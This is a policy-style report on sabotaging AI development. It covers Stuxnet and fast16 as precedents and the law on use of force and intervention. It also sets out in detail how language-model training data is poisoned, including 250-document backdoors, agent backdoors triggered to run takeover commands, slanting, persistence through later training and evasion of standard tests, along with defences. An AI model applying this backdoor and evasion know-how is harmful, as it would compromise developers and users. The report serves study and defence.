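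Nobody has shown what fast16 achieved. No victim has come forward, and it isn't clear when it was used or whether the engineers ever found it. There is also some doubt about how much weapons work remained in Iran for fast16 to disrupt. In 2007, American intelligence agencies concluded Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed Iran had revived it in 2005. Albright thinks the work continued on a much smaller scale, through computer simulation alone. Without physical tests to compare the simulations with, their results would have been more important and easier to falsify.

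### Stuxnet at Natanz

Far more is known about Stuxnet. According to extensive reporting, the US and Israel developed it, though neither government has officially acknowledged doing so. *Iran's Cyber Threat*, by Anderson and Sadjadpour, dates the main disclosure to June 2012, when David Sanger of the New York Times described Operation Olympic Games, the secret programme behind Stuxnet.

Zetter reports that a mole working for Dutch intelligence installed an early version of Stuxnet at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in autumn 2007. Stuxnet raised the pressure inside the centrifuges and, in later versions, changed their speed, while showing operators false readings that looked normal. It did its damage gradually so that engineers would struggle to find the cause. They had no obvious reason to suspect software, because Iran's centrifuges were already unreliable, with perhaps one in ten failing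 in an ordinary year.

Fast16 and Stuxnet seem to have been in development at about the same time, possibly as parts of one campaign. Stuxnet's developers registered internet addresses for it in November 2005 and tested it in the US early in 2006. SentinelOne dates fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, but it compares the year fast16 was built with the year the public learned of Stuxnet, a comparison that Antiy and Zetter both object to.

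Zetter (2011) places the worst damage in 2009. In January 2010, international inspectors reviewing camera footage from Natanz were stunned by how fast workers were replacing centrifuges, according to the WIRED article excerpted in Slashdot's *How Investigators Deciphered Stuxnet*. Later that year Stuxnet spread beyond the plant and crashed other computers, which led to its discovery. In November 2010 President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

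The usual estimate of the damage is about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond proposed it in December 2010 in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, an Institute report. They based it on inspectors' counts and Stuxnet's code, which was written for groups of centrifuges arranged like those at Natanz. Iran had about 8,700 centrifuges installed in late 2009, so the loss was about 11%, though some of those machines would have broken anyway.

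### How much time Stuxnet cost Iran

American officials told Sanger that Operation Olympic Games had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. They had an interest in the operation's reputation, and other experts he consulted were more sceptical.

The inspectors' figures suggest a delay much shorter than two years. Iran had 4,920 centrifuges enriching uranium in May 2009, 3,936 that November and 4,816 a year later. If the plant ran a fifth below capacity for a whole year, it would lose about two and a half months of output. But output rose over that period, because the remaining centrifuges worked better. The delay could have reached two years only if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, or if its engineers lost a great deal of time looking for the fault. Both are plausible, but neither can be inferred from the number of broken centrifuges.

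In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay judged the damage modest. He argued that such an operation takes so much intelligence, testing and engineering that it helps strong states against weak ones, and only marginally. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and noted that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attack. She thought Stuxnet might even have helped Iran on balance by alerting it to a weakness it could then correct.

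Bombing can have the same drawback. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor prompted Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme with more money and staff. The effect of sabotaging an AI project therefore depends on the target's response as well as the weeks of work lost.

Zetter thinks the engineers' loss of confidence was a more lasting effect. After Stuxnet became public, Iranian engineers could suspect sabotage behind any ordinary glitch. This effect is hard to measure and may explain the higher estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed the nuclear programme. The published evidence supports a delay of months better than one of years.

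### The Soviet pipeline story

A much older story would be the most spectacular case of software sabotage, if it were true. Thomas Reed, who had served on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, told it in his 2004 memoir *At the Abyss*. The CIA had learned from a Soviet officer spying for France which Western technologies the Soviet Union wanted to steal. Reed wrote that the agency arranged for the Soviets to obtain doctored control software from a Canadian company, and that the software later made the pumps and valves of a Siberian gas pipeline malfunction, causing a huge explosion in the summer of 1982.

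No independent evidence of that explosion has appeared. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the region, said that the only comparable accident that year happened in April, hurt nobody and resulted from poor construction. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, found Reed's account unconvincing and noted that the CIA had not confirmed it.

Part of the background is better supported. Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed feeding the Soviets faulty goods, described the operation in *The Farewell Dossier*, which a CIA journal published in 1996. He wrote that doctored chips had got into Soviet military equipment and that flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, but he did not mention an explosion.

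Weiss's account is more useful for AI because anyone who relies on stolen or smuggled technology can't ask the maker to fix it and is unlikely to complain publicly if it fails. This includes Chinese developers who use smuggled chips.

### What carries over to a training run

*Fast16* (2026), from the Swiss security blog DCOD, calls the corruption of AI training data a direct extension of fast16's strategy. This is an opinion, but the two are similar in that both attack integrity and leave the machines running.

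AI developers can check their results more easily than engineers who run simulations. Engineers run a simulation because they don't know the answer, and if they can't do a physical test, they have little to compare the result with. AI developers can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers. They also measure its prediction errors continuously during training, so a sudden deterioration shows up quickly.

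Models also tolerate small errors well. Developers train them with low-precision arithmetic for speed, and small random errors tend to cancel out. A saboteur would need errors that all push in one direction, large enough to do harm but too small to show in the developer's measurements. That may be possible for a skill the developer rarely tests, but it would be much harder for the model's general ability.

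Ordinary faults would give the saboteur some cover. In its report on the Llama 3 models (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. It attributed six to silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without warning. Google wrote in its first report on Gemini (2023) that it expected such corruption to affect training every week or two. Because the problem is so common, Google had built tools to catch it. Its engineers could repeat a computation exactly to find a faulty machine, and they scanned idle machines for defects. These tools were meant for accidents, but they would also catch some sabotage.

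Saved copies of a model limit the loss from tampering. Suppose a training run costs $500 million and takes 90 days, or about $5.6 million a day. If the developer notices the tampering after ten days and has a clean copy from before it began, the wasted computing costs about $56 million. The whole $500 million is at risk only if the tampering begins early and nobody notices until the end.

A saboteur who wanted to imitate fast16 closely might leave the main training run alone and tamper with the smaller experiments that come before it. Developers use these experiments to decide which methods to scale up. If the results made a good method look bad, the researchers might permanently abandon it. They would probably check a small experiment less carefully than a run costing hundreds of millions. However, rival laboratories often try similar ideas, and a developer might learn from a competitor's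 success that it had been wrong to drop the method.

Either plan would require extensive inside knowledge. Fast16's creators apparently kept up with about ten versions of commercial software that outsiders could buy and study. But an AI developer's training code is private and may change every week, so a saboteur would need continuing access to it.

Loss of confidence may be the effect that carries over best to AI. Rid told WIRED that fast16 gives the few likely targets of such operations reason to distrust their computers' results, potentially going back decades. An AI developer that found similar software on its machines would have to doubt its earlier experiments too, and checking them might take longer than repeating them.

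### When a cyber operation counts as force

Whether such sabotage is a use of force depends mostly on its consequences. Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) says that a cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The phrase comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, where the court used it to distinguish armed attacks from lesser incidents.

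The experts consider a cyber operation a use of force if it kills people or does more than trivial damage to objects. For less clear cases, they list eight non-binding factors that they expect governments to weigh. The table applies these factors to Stuxnet, fast16 and an invented case in which a foreign intelligence agency secretly corrupts a private company's $500 million training run. The company discovers at the end that the model is useless, but all its chips still work.

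| Factor | Stuxnet | Fast16 | Ruined training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: how bad is the harm? | About 1,000 broken centrifuges, nobody hurt | Unknown, no known physical damage | $500 million lost, no physical damage |
| Immediacy: how soon does it appear? | Over months | Probably over months or years | After months |
| Directness: how closely does the harm follow from the operation? | Closely | Only through engineers' mistaken decisions | Closely |
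| Invasiveness: how far did the saboteur intrude on protected systems? | Very far | Probably very far | Very far |
| Measurability: can anyone quantify the harm? | Roughly | No | Money yes, strategic loss no |
| Military character: is there a link to military activity? | Arguable | Arguable | Weak, unless the model was for military use |
| State involvement: how close is the link to a state? | Close, on the reported facts | Probably close | Close, by assumption |
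| Presumptive legality: do states generally accept such acts? | No | Unclear | Unclear |

Severity matters most in judging whether a cyber operation is a use of force. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, said in 2013 that its experts all agreed Stuxnet was an act of force because it had destroyed equipment. They disagreed on whether it also reached the higher threshold of an armed attack. Van Dine (2016) notes that Stuxnet never put human lives or the environment in danger, which is a reason to think it fell short of that threshold. The US government treats the two thresholds as the same and holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger self-defence. On that view, if Stuxnet was unlawful, Iran had a right to respond with necessary and proportionate force while the attack continued. Iran never formally claimed such a right.

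Fast16 probably falls below the threshold. According to Albright, its victims lost time and morale. No government has said that such losses are enough to cross it. The judgment would change if a false result had led someone to build equipment that exploded, but there is no sign that this happened.

Whether a ruined training run would be a use of force is harder to judge, because some governments would count severe effects that aren't physical. The Netherlands said in 2019 that it could not rule out treating an operation with very serious financial or economic impact as a use of force. France took a similar position that year, and would consider who carried out the operation, how deeply they intruded and what they targeted. In 2021 Norway gave the example of sabotage against a country's banking system that caused widespread economic harm. American officials have usually stressed physical consequences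 like those of a bomb or missile.

Even on the broader view, $500 million is probably too little. It is less than 0.002% of a year's American output, and Norway's example involves harm across a whole economy. The drafters of the UN Charter also rejected a Brazilian proposal in 1945 to ban economic coercion along with force, which is a reason not to count money alone. The comparison isn't exact, because a state that refuses to trade withholds something of its own, while a saboteur ruins someone else's property. A government might argue that it had lost its lead in AI, which is worth far more than the computing bill, but it would have to show that this run would have kept it ahead.

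The answer could be the opposite if the saboteur instead burned out 100 chips worth $40,000 each. The loss would be only $4 million, but the damage would be physical, so the Tallinn experts would probably call it a use of force. A state that wants to slow a rival without giving it a claim of self-defence therefore has a legal reason to corrupt the computation and leave the chips intact. Corrupting the computation could still violate sovereignty or count as a prohibited intervention, and the victim could then respond with countermeasures.

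## Poisoning training data: what the experiments and one real campaign show

Data poisoning damages a model through the developer's own training run, without harming the developer's chips. Researchers have shown that it can be cheap and that it works on models much smaller than the leading ones. There is no public evidence that a state has done it to a rival's model. The closest real campaign uses Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, and researchers disagree about how much it has affected chatbots.

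### How altered examples change a model

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. The training software then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. One document hardly changes the parameters, but the effects of many documents that shift them in the same direction can add up. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that large models withstand a lot of random noise in their training data, but a minuscule amount of deliberate noise can cause specific mistakes.

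The number of poisoned documents a saboteur needs also depends on what else the training data contains about the subject. A few hundred false articles about aspirin would compete with an enormous number of accurate ones. But if a strange string of characters appears only in the saboteur's documents, the model learns what should follow it from those documents alone. This probably explains why some backdoors require so few documents.

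A saboteur might have any of four aims:

- to degrade the whole model, so that it gets worse at everything;
- to plant a backdoor;
- to slant what the model says about a chosen subject;
- to make the owner distrust the model, whether or not anything is wrong with it.

The first three roughly match the types of attack that Hershkovitz (2026) describes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli think tank. He treats lost trust as a consequence of poisoning, but it might also be a state's goal.

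A saboteur can poison the data used in pretraining, when the model is trained on a huge amount of web text, or in later training, when the developer uses much smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Hershkovitz considers the smaller datasets easier to influence, though a saboteur would usually need an insider to reach them.

Many chatbots also search the web while answering a question. If the search turns up a page with false information, the answer may be wrong even though the model itself is sound. The developer can fix this retrieval problem by blocking the page, which is much easier than removing something the model learned in training.

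### Getting text into someone else's training data

Carlini and colleagues examined ten popular image collections to see whether an outsider could tamper with training data. One of them, LAION-400M, has about 400 million captioned pictures. The collections are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the addresses had lapsed, so an outsider could have bought them and changed the pictures that later developers received. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, the buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten collections, and 0.79% of the most exposed one.

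The researchers warned the people who maintain the collections, and six of the ten now provide a way to check that a picture hasn't changed. The $60 is therefore a past price, and it would have bought only the chance to alter some pictures, which is far less than ruining a model.

Language models learn mostly from crawled web pages, which developers filter heavily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a stranger's comment on a web page would get through. They scanned 181,857 pages and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments survived when software reduced the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives the chance for a page picked at random:

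0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

That is small, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the training set whose filters Graf and colleagues used. At a rate of 0.13%, a saboteur choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into the set. Graf and colleagues also tested online advertisements, which would not work because their text never reaches the crawler's copy of the page.

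The estimate could be too high, because the researchers posted nothing on real websites and some sites block automated comments. It also relies on one public set of filters. A saboteur targeting a particular company would have to guess what its private filters let through.

### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that attacking a larger model takes nearly the same number of poisoned documents as attacking a smaller one. Until then, researchers had usually described poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or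 500 poisoned documents to the training data for each. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

To see how small a share this is, start with the length of the documents. They averaged 1,680 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The researchers gave each model about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The 13-billion-parameter model therefore read about 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned share was

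420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

For the smallest model, which read 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of its training text. Earlier experiments had typically assumed that the saboteur controlled 0.1% of the text. For the largest model, that would have meant 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as it took.

The leading models are much bigger than any of these. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from roughly 15 trillion tokens. In a training set of that size, 250 such documents would make up about one token in 36 million. Nobody has published a test of whether they would still be enough. The trend from 600 million to 13 billion parameters suggests they might be, but applying it to much larger models is an extrapolation.

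Gibberish is also about the least useful behaviour a saboteur could plant. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents. But they got similar results with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. In a separate experiment, they trained an existing model further so that it obeyed harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

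In a newer experiment, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that a hostile state might actually want. It made AI agents, which carry out commands on a user's computer, run a command that would give an outsider control of the computer. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The largest model produced the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts containing the more effective of two triggers.

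The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt, and the headline figure counts a success if the command appeared in any of them. They argue that a real agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker would need only one success. But under this measure, the agent could ignore the trigger most of the time and still score highly.

The dose was also large. At 0.1%, it came to about half a million short documents. Graf and colleagues estimate that a saboteur posting comments on random pages would have to try almost 400 million pages to get that many into a training set. Hu and colleagues also tried a dose of 2,500 documents with the less effective trigger. The largest model then produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, down from about 20%, though they ran that test only once. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but reliably controlling an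 agent seems to take many more.

### Whether later training removes the poison

Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic later training, and they call earlier findings on whether backdoors survive it inconclusive. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The experiments published in 2026 add mixed evidence.

Graf and colleagues tried to slant their models' preferences between competing companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the company the attack favoured 52.5% of the time, close to chance. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised this to 71.5%, and poisoning only 0.001% raised it to 63.7%. Training the models afterwards to follow instructions, using clean data, removed most of the slant. It removed more from the larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor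 became stronger as the models grew. The table shows what remained after later training when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned.

| Experiment | Parameters | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted preference (Graf and colleagues) | 65 million | 7.4 points above a clean model |
| | 260 million | 4.9 points |
| | 1.3 billion | 2.6 points |
| Agent backdoor, more effective trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 0.6 billion | 13.1% of prompts |
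| | 1.7 billion | 51.9% of prompts |
| | 4 billion | 92.7% of prompts |

The two measures are different, so the numbers are not directly comparable. One plausible reason for the opposite trends is that later training includes plenty of ordinary questions and answers, which pull a slanted model back towards normal. It is much less likely to include the situation that triggers a backdoor, so nothing corrects the backdoor. If that is right, a saboteur could expect a backdoor to last longer than propaganda.

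Neither experiment shows what would happen in a leading model. Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe at that scale, but say they lacked the computing power to confirm this. Their backdoor always produced the same command, and they don't know whether poisoning could teach an agent subtler behavior that would survive later training, such as writing slightly insecure code tailored to each project.

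### Finding the poison

Developers judge a new model mainly by its scores on standard tests, which are poor at revealing poisoned training data. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests before further training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the malicious command.

False facts can cause the same problem, and they need no trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to test prompts rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard language tests stayed the same. A medical chatbot would still be usable after a rise of that size, but it could give some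 patients dangerous advice despite good test scores.

Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that compared the model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but about a fifth of the passages it flagged were false alarms. The method needs a reliable database, which exists for medicine but not for most of what people ask a general chatbot.

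Other defences are meant to keep the poison out of the training data. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat readers' comments separately from the main text of a page, and compare copies of the page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Some developers now use AI to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims about companies survived, as one would expect, since rewriting is supposed to preserve meaning.

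Filters also have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, a filter that catches 90% of a saboteur's 5,000 still lets through 500, twice as many as he needs. Hershkovitz sees problems with the alternatives too, describing audits of finished models as expensive and liable to miss small distortions, and methods for removing poison from a trained model as immature.

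Hu and colleagues trust monitoring an agent's actions more, because the agent must eventually run the harmful command, whatever the trigger. The developer can confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer, screen its commands before they run, or require a person to approve the risky ones. These precautions would limit the damage even if nobody found the poison. They would do less for a model that only gives advice, because a slanted answer looks like any other.

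### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which has no connection to the newspaper of that name, consists of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, an American company that tracks misinformation, estimates that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

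The network seems to have few human readers. The Decoder reports that one of its sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected that the sites were really aimed at AI, and called the practice "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). Members of the group cautiously described this as a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Low readership is weak evidence of such a plan, because many websites have few readers.

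In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that the plan was working. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread, and found that they repeated the false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the chatbots identified the claim as disinformation in 48% of answers and gave no clear answer in another 18%. The same month, DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reported finding the network's material in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). The material also appeared on Wikipedia, which may matter more for training because developers use Wikipedia heavily.

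*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in Harvard's Misinformation Review, reported a very different result. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the disinformation and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those 34 cited it to support a false claim. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot.

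The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 citations came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about well-known false claims, which journalists had already debunked, produced none. The researchers argue that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

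They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones meant to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as false. The last criticism seems to conflict with The Decoder's breakdown, which lists flagged claims separately. The choice of questions probably explains more of the difference. Five of the 13 questions in the Harvard study came from NewsGuard, and those five produced 14 of the 34 citations.

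NewsGuard's 33% is best read as the failure rate when someone asks about a false story that few reliable outlets have covered. The 5% comes from a small, single-day test using mixed questions in English. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter Pravda's claims, which would depend on what they ask. An informal check in November 2025, published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), found no Pravda citations, but its author called it anecdotal.

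Data voids and deliberate grooming can also occur together. Lawfare explains that a propagandist can exploit a void by repeating a story across many fringe sites until a chatbot finds little else. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may create a void on purpose. Their results are good evidence that the campaign has had little effect on most questions, but they don't rule out deliberate grooming.

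Neither study shows whether Pravda has poisoned any training data. When a chatbot cites a web page, it has usually found the page by searching the web while answering. Even NewsGuard's summary describes the target as the chatbots' "retrieved data". To show that the network had changed a model, researchers would have to switch off the search function and compare the model's answers with those of a similar model that was not trained on the articles. No such comparison has appeared in this dispute.

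The experiments give some reason to doubt that training is the main route. Developers routinely remove duplicate documents, and the network consists largely of copied articles. Its claims about the war in Ukraine also have to compete with a vast amount of other reporting. In Graf and colleagues' larger models, slanted content lost most of its effect in later training. The AI Incident Database's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) files the case under an incident in which the network is "allegedly" seeding AI models, which has still not been proven.

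### Poisoning as a state weapon

Poisoning is cheap by the standards of covert action. Fast16 and Stuxnet required years of work and detailed knowledge of the target, while Carlini and colleagues could have bought their share of LAION-400M for a small sum. Help Net Security concludes from the finding about 250 documents that contaminating a rival's training data would be cheap sabotage. That is true of planting a simple backdoor, but it doesn't follow that a state could set back a rival's AI programme as cheaply.

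None of the main experiments made a model worse in general. Their designers wanted the poison to stay hidden, so they did not test how much damage an outsider could do. But a saboteur who wanted a model to fail at everything would need a very large amount of bad text, which the developer's filters and monitoring of the training run would probably catch. Poisoned web pages therefore look like a poor tool for a state that hopes to gain six months in the race. In the inequality used earlier for MAIM, they reduce the cost of the operation and probably the chance of identification, but do little to reduce the chance of rival dominance.

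An intelligence agency could plant a backdoor in a rival's model, wait until the rival's government or army depended on it, and then trigger the backdoor in a crisis. Hershkovitz calls this dormant poisoning. It would take a lot of patience and luck, because the poisoned pages have to get into the right training run, the backdoor has to survive later training, and the developer must not replace the model before the crisis comes. The agency could test the trigger if the model is open to the public, but would have to guess whether it works on a secret military model.

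The saboteur would also have little control over who else was harmed. Developers in many countries train on the same public web pages, so a Chinese or American agency that poisoned those pages could end up with the backdoor in its own country's models. Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger reduces this problem because it consists of text that would occur naturally on a chosen organisation's computers. Many models might carry the backdoor, but it would seldom activate anywhere else. The saboteur could also target a language with little text online. Graf and colleagues warn that poison could make up a larger share of the text in such languages, so their speakers would be more exposed than users of English or Chinese.

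A government might value poisoning training data because it would be hard to trace. The saboteur never has to enter the victim's network, and the victim may find only anonymous text that thousands of people could have written. Whether the operation would be lawful depends partly on whether the states are at war.

There is still no confirmed case of a state using poisoned data to sabotage a rival's model. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of any kind on web-scale training data. Hershkovitz says in his summary that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but later writes that attacks on language models already in use remain "largely theoretical". His four main examples support the second statement better. Two were research: the work on LAION and Wikipedia, and a study of a model for prescribing the blood thinner warfarin. In the third, from 2016, users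 of Microsoft's Tay chatbot taught it to misbehave. The fourth is Pravda, which tries to influence what chatbots tell people and would gain nothing if they stopped working.

The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring, because a successful backdoor would stay hidden until someone used it. Fast16 sat in a public archive for nine years before anyone worked out what it did. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about poison in their own models.

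A state that mainly wanted its rival to distrust a model might only need to claim to have poisoned it. The developer would struggle to disprove the claim, since no test can rule out every possible trigger. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets. Western reports that overstate the campaigns' effect help them do this.

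No experiment has measured how much distrust such a claim would cause. False claims would probably cause less distrust if repeated. The saboteur might have to reveal a working trigger to be believed, but the developer could then block it and search for the documents that planted it.

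## Corrupting China's AI training data: a test of the law of peacetime sabotage

Corrupting a rival's training data does not physically damage machines, so it would usually fall below the threshold for a use of force. Two other rules might still forbid it in peacetime: the ban on intervention and, if it is a rule at all, respect for sovereignty. In *"Attacking" Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023), a chapter in a book on data and armed conflict, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They conclude that carefully designed operations need not break international law, but say they are not advocating such operations.

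### Corn and Jensen's argument

Their 2024 summary for the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* of Articles of War, a West Point law blog, begins with the strategic advantage in AI that China gains by collecting data on a huge scale. The US might offset that advantage by poisoning, altering or blocking the data.

Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force, so the US would not need to justify it as self-defence.

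Corn and Jensen next consider prohibited intervention, which requires coercion in a matter reserved to the state. Whether the data belongs to the government or to a company may affect whether the matter is reserved, but it has little bearing on coercion, which depends on the result the saboteur intends. The US might be coercing China if it corrupted data to dictate China's actions or to deprive China of a legally protected prerogative. Corn and Jensen would judge each case separately, because there is little or no state practice to go on.

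They also consider whether China's development of AI could give the US a legal excuse for sabotage. It is extremely unlikely to count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the US almost certainly couldn't claim self-defence. In most cases it isn't a prohibited intervention either, so the US usually couldn't justify the operation as a countermeasure. The operation would therefore generally have to be lawful in its own right.

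Corn and Jensen think that some operations would be lawful. They find no rule against cyber sabotage as such, just as they find none against espionage. If an operation stays below the threshold of force and avoids coercion, they see nothing else in international law that forbids it.

This last step follows a traditional principle that states may do whatever no rule forbids. Lawyers trace it to the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice said that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. But the court also said in that judgment that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. If altering a file on a server in Beijing counts as exercising power in China, *Lotus* supports the opposite conclusion.

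The summary also cites earlier sabotage between states that were not at war, but these cases help the argument less than they seem to. In 1916 German agents blew up munitions at the Black Tom depot in New York harbour while the US was still neutral. The US later sought compensation, and a claims commission found Germany responsible in 1939. The summary also cites the Soviet pipeline explosion of 1982, for which no independent evidence has appeared. Even well-documented sabotage doesn't show that states consider it lawful, because they sometimes do things they know to be unlawful.

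### What makes an intervention coercive

The International Court of Justice set out the rule on intervention in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. A state may not coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. China's plan to lead the world in AI is clearly such a matter. A Chinese company's choice of training data is less clearly one, because the government may have had no part in it.

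On the narrow reading, a state coerces another by making it do something, or give something up, against its will. The Netherlands took this view in a 2019 letter to its parliament, which said that coercion must aim to change the target state's behaviour. Suella Braverman argued for a broader reading as Britain's attorney general, in the speech *International Law in Future Frontiers* (Braverman, 2022). She thought depriving a state of control over a matter it may decide freely could be enough, even if nobody can name a particular act that it had to perform or abandon. She accepted that the exact limits were unsettled. Lawfare's *A Frontier Without Direction* called the speech a missed opportunity to clarify them.

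The African Union also defines coercion broadly, as a policy designed to restrain another state's will, according to the text in Cyber Law Toolkit's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*. The policy need not succeed or leave the victim with no choice.

Suppose the US secretly corrupts Chinese datasets and demands nothing, because it only wants to delay China's next model by six months. On the narrow reading, this probably isn't coercion, since the Chinese government keeps the same policy and gets a worse result. On the broad reading, China could argue that it is coercion because China has lost control over the pace of its AI development. If the US instead tells China that the sabotage will continue until China abandons its most dangerous research, that is coercion on both readings.

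This is awkward for MAIM, because a government that announced which projects it would sabotage, and why, would make coercion easier to prove.

Lawyers disagree about whether one state can coerce another that doesn't know what is happening. Braverman assumed it can, since she described covert operations that would break the rule. But Masahiro Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, argues in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) that secretly manipulating training data leaves a government free to choose its policy, and so falls outside even the British reading. That seems right for a small operation against one company, but if poisoning crippled AI systems across a country, Braverman's wording could cover it.

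Corn and Jensen's test covers depriving a state of a protected prerogative, so it is close to the broad reading. If American officials wrote down that they aimed to stop China from becoming the leading AI power by 2030, China could use that test to argue that they had broken the law.

### Whether sovereignty is a rule

If an operation involves no coercion, its legality may depend on sovereignty. Governments all agree that states are sovereign, but disagree about whether infringing another state's sovereignty is illegal in itself or only when it breaks a more specific rule that protects sovereignty, such as the ban on intervention.

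Corn had taken the second view before he wrote with Jensen. He was a senior lawyer at the US Defense Department, and Robert Taylor was a former one, when they published *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (Corn and Taylor, 2017). The paper challenged the premise that sovereignty by itself bars certain cyber operations. The United Kingdom has held a similar position since 2018. Braverman said the general concept of sovereignty was not a clear enough basis for any prohibition beyond non-intervention.

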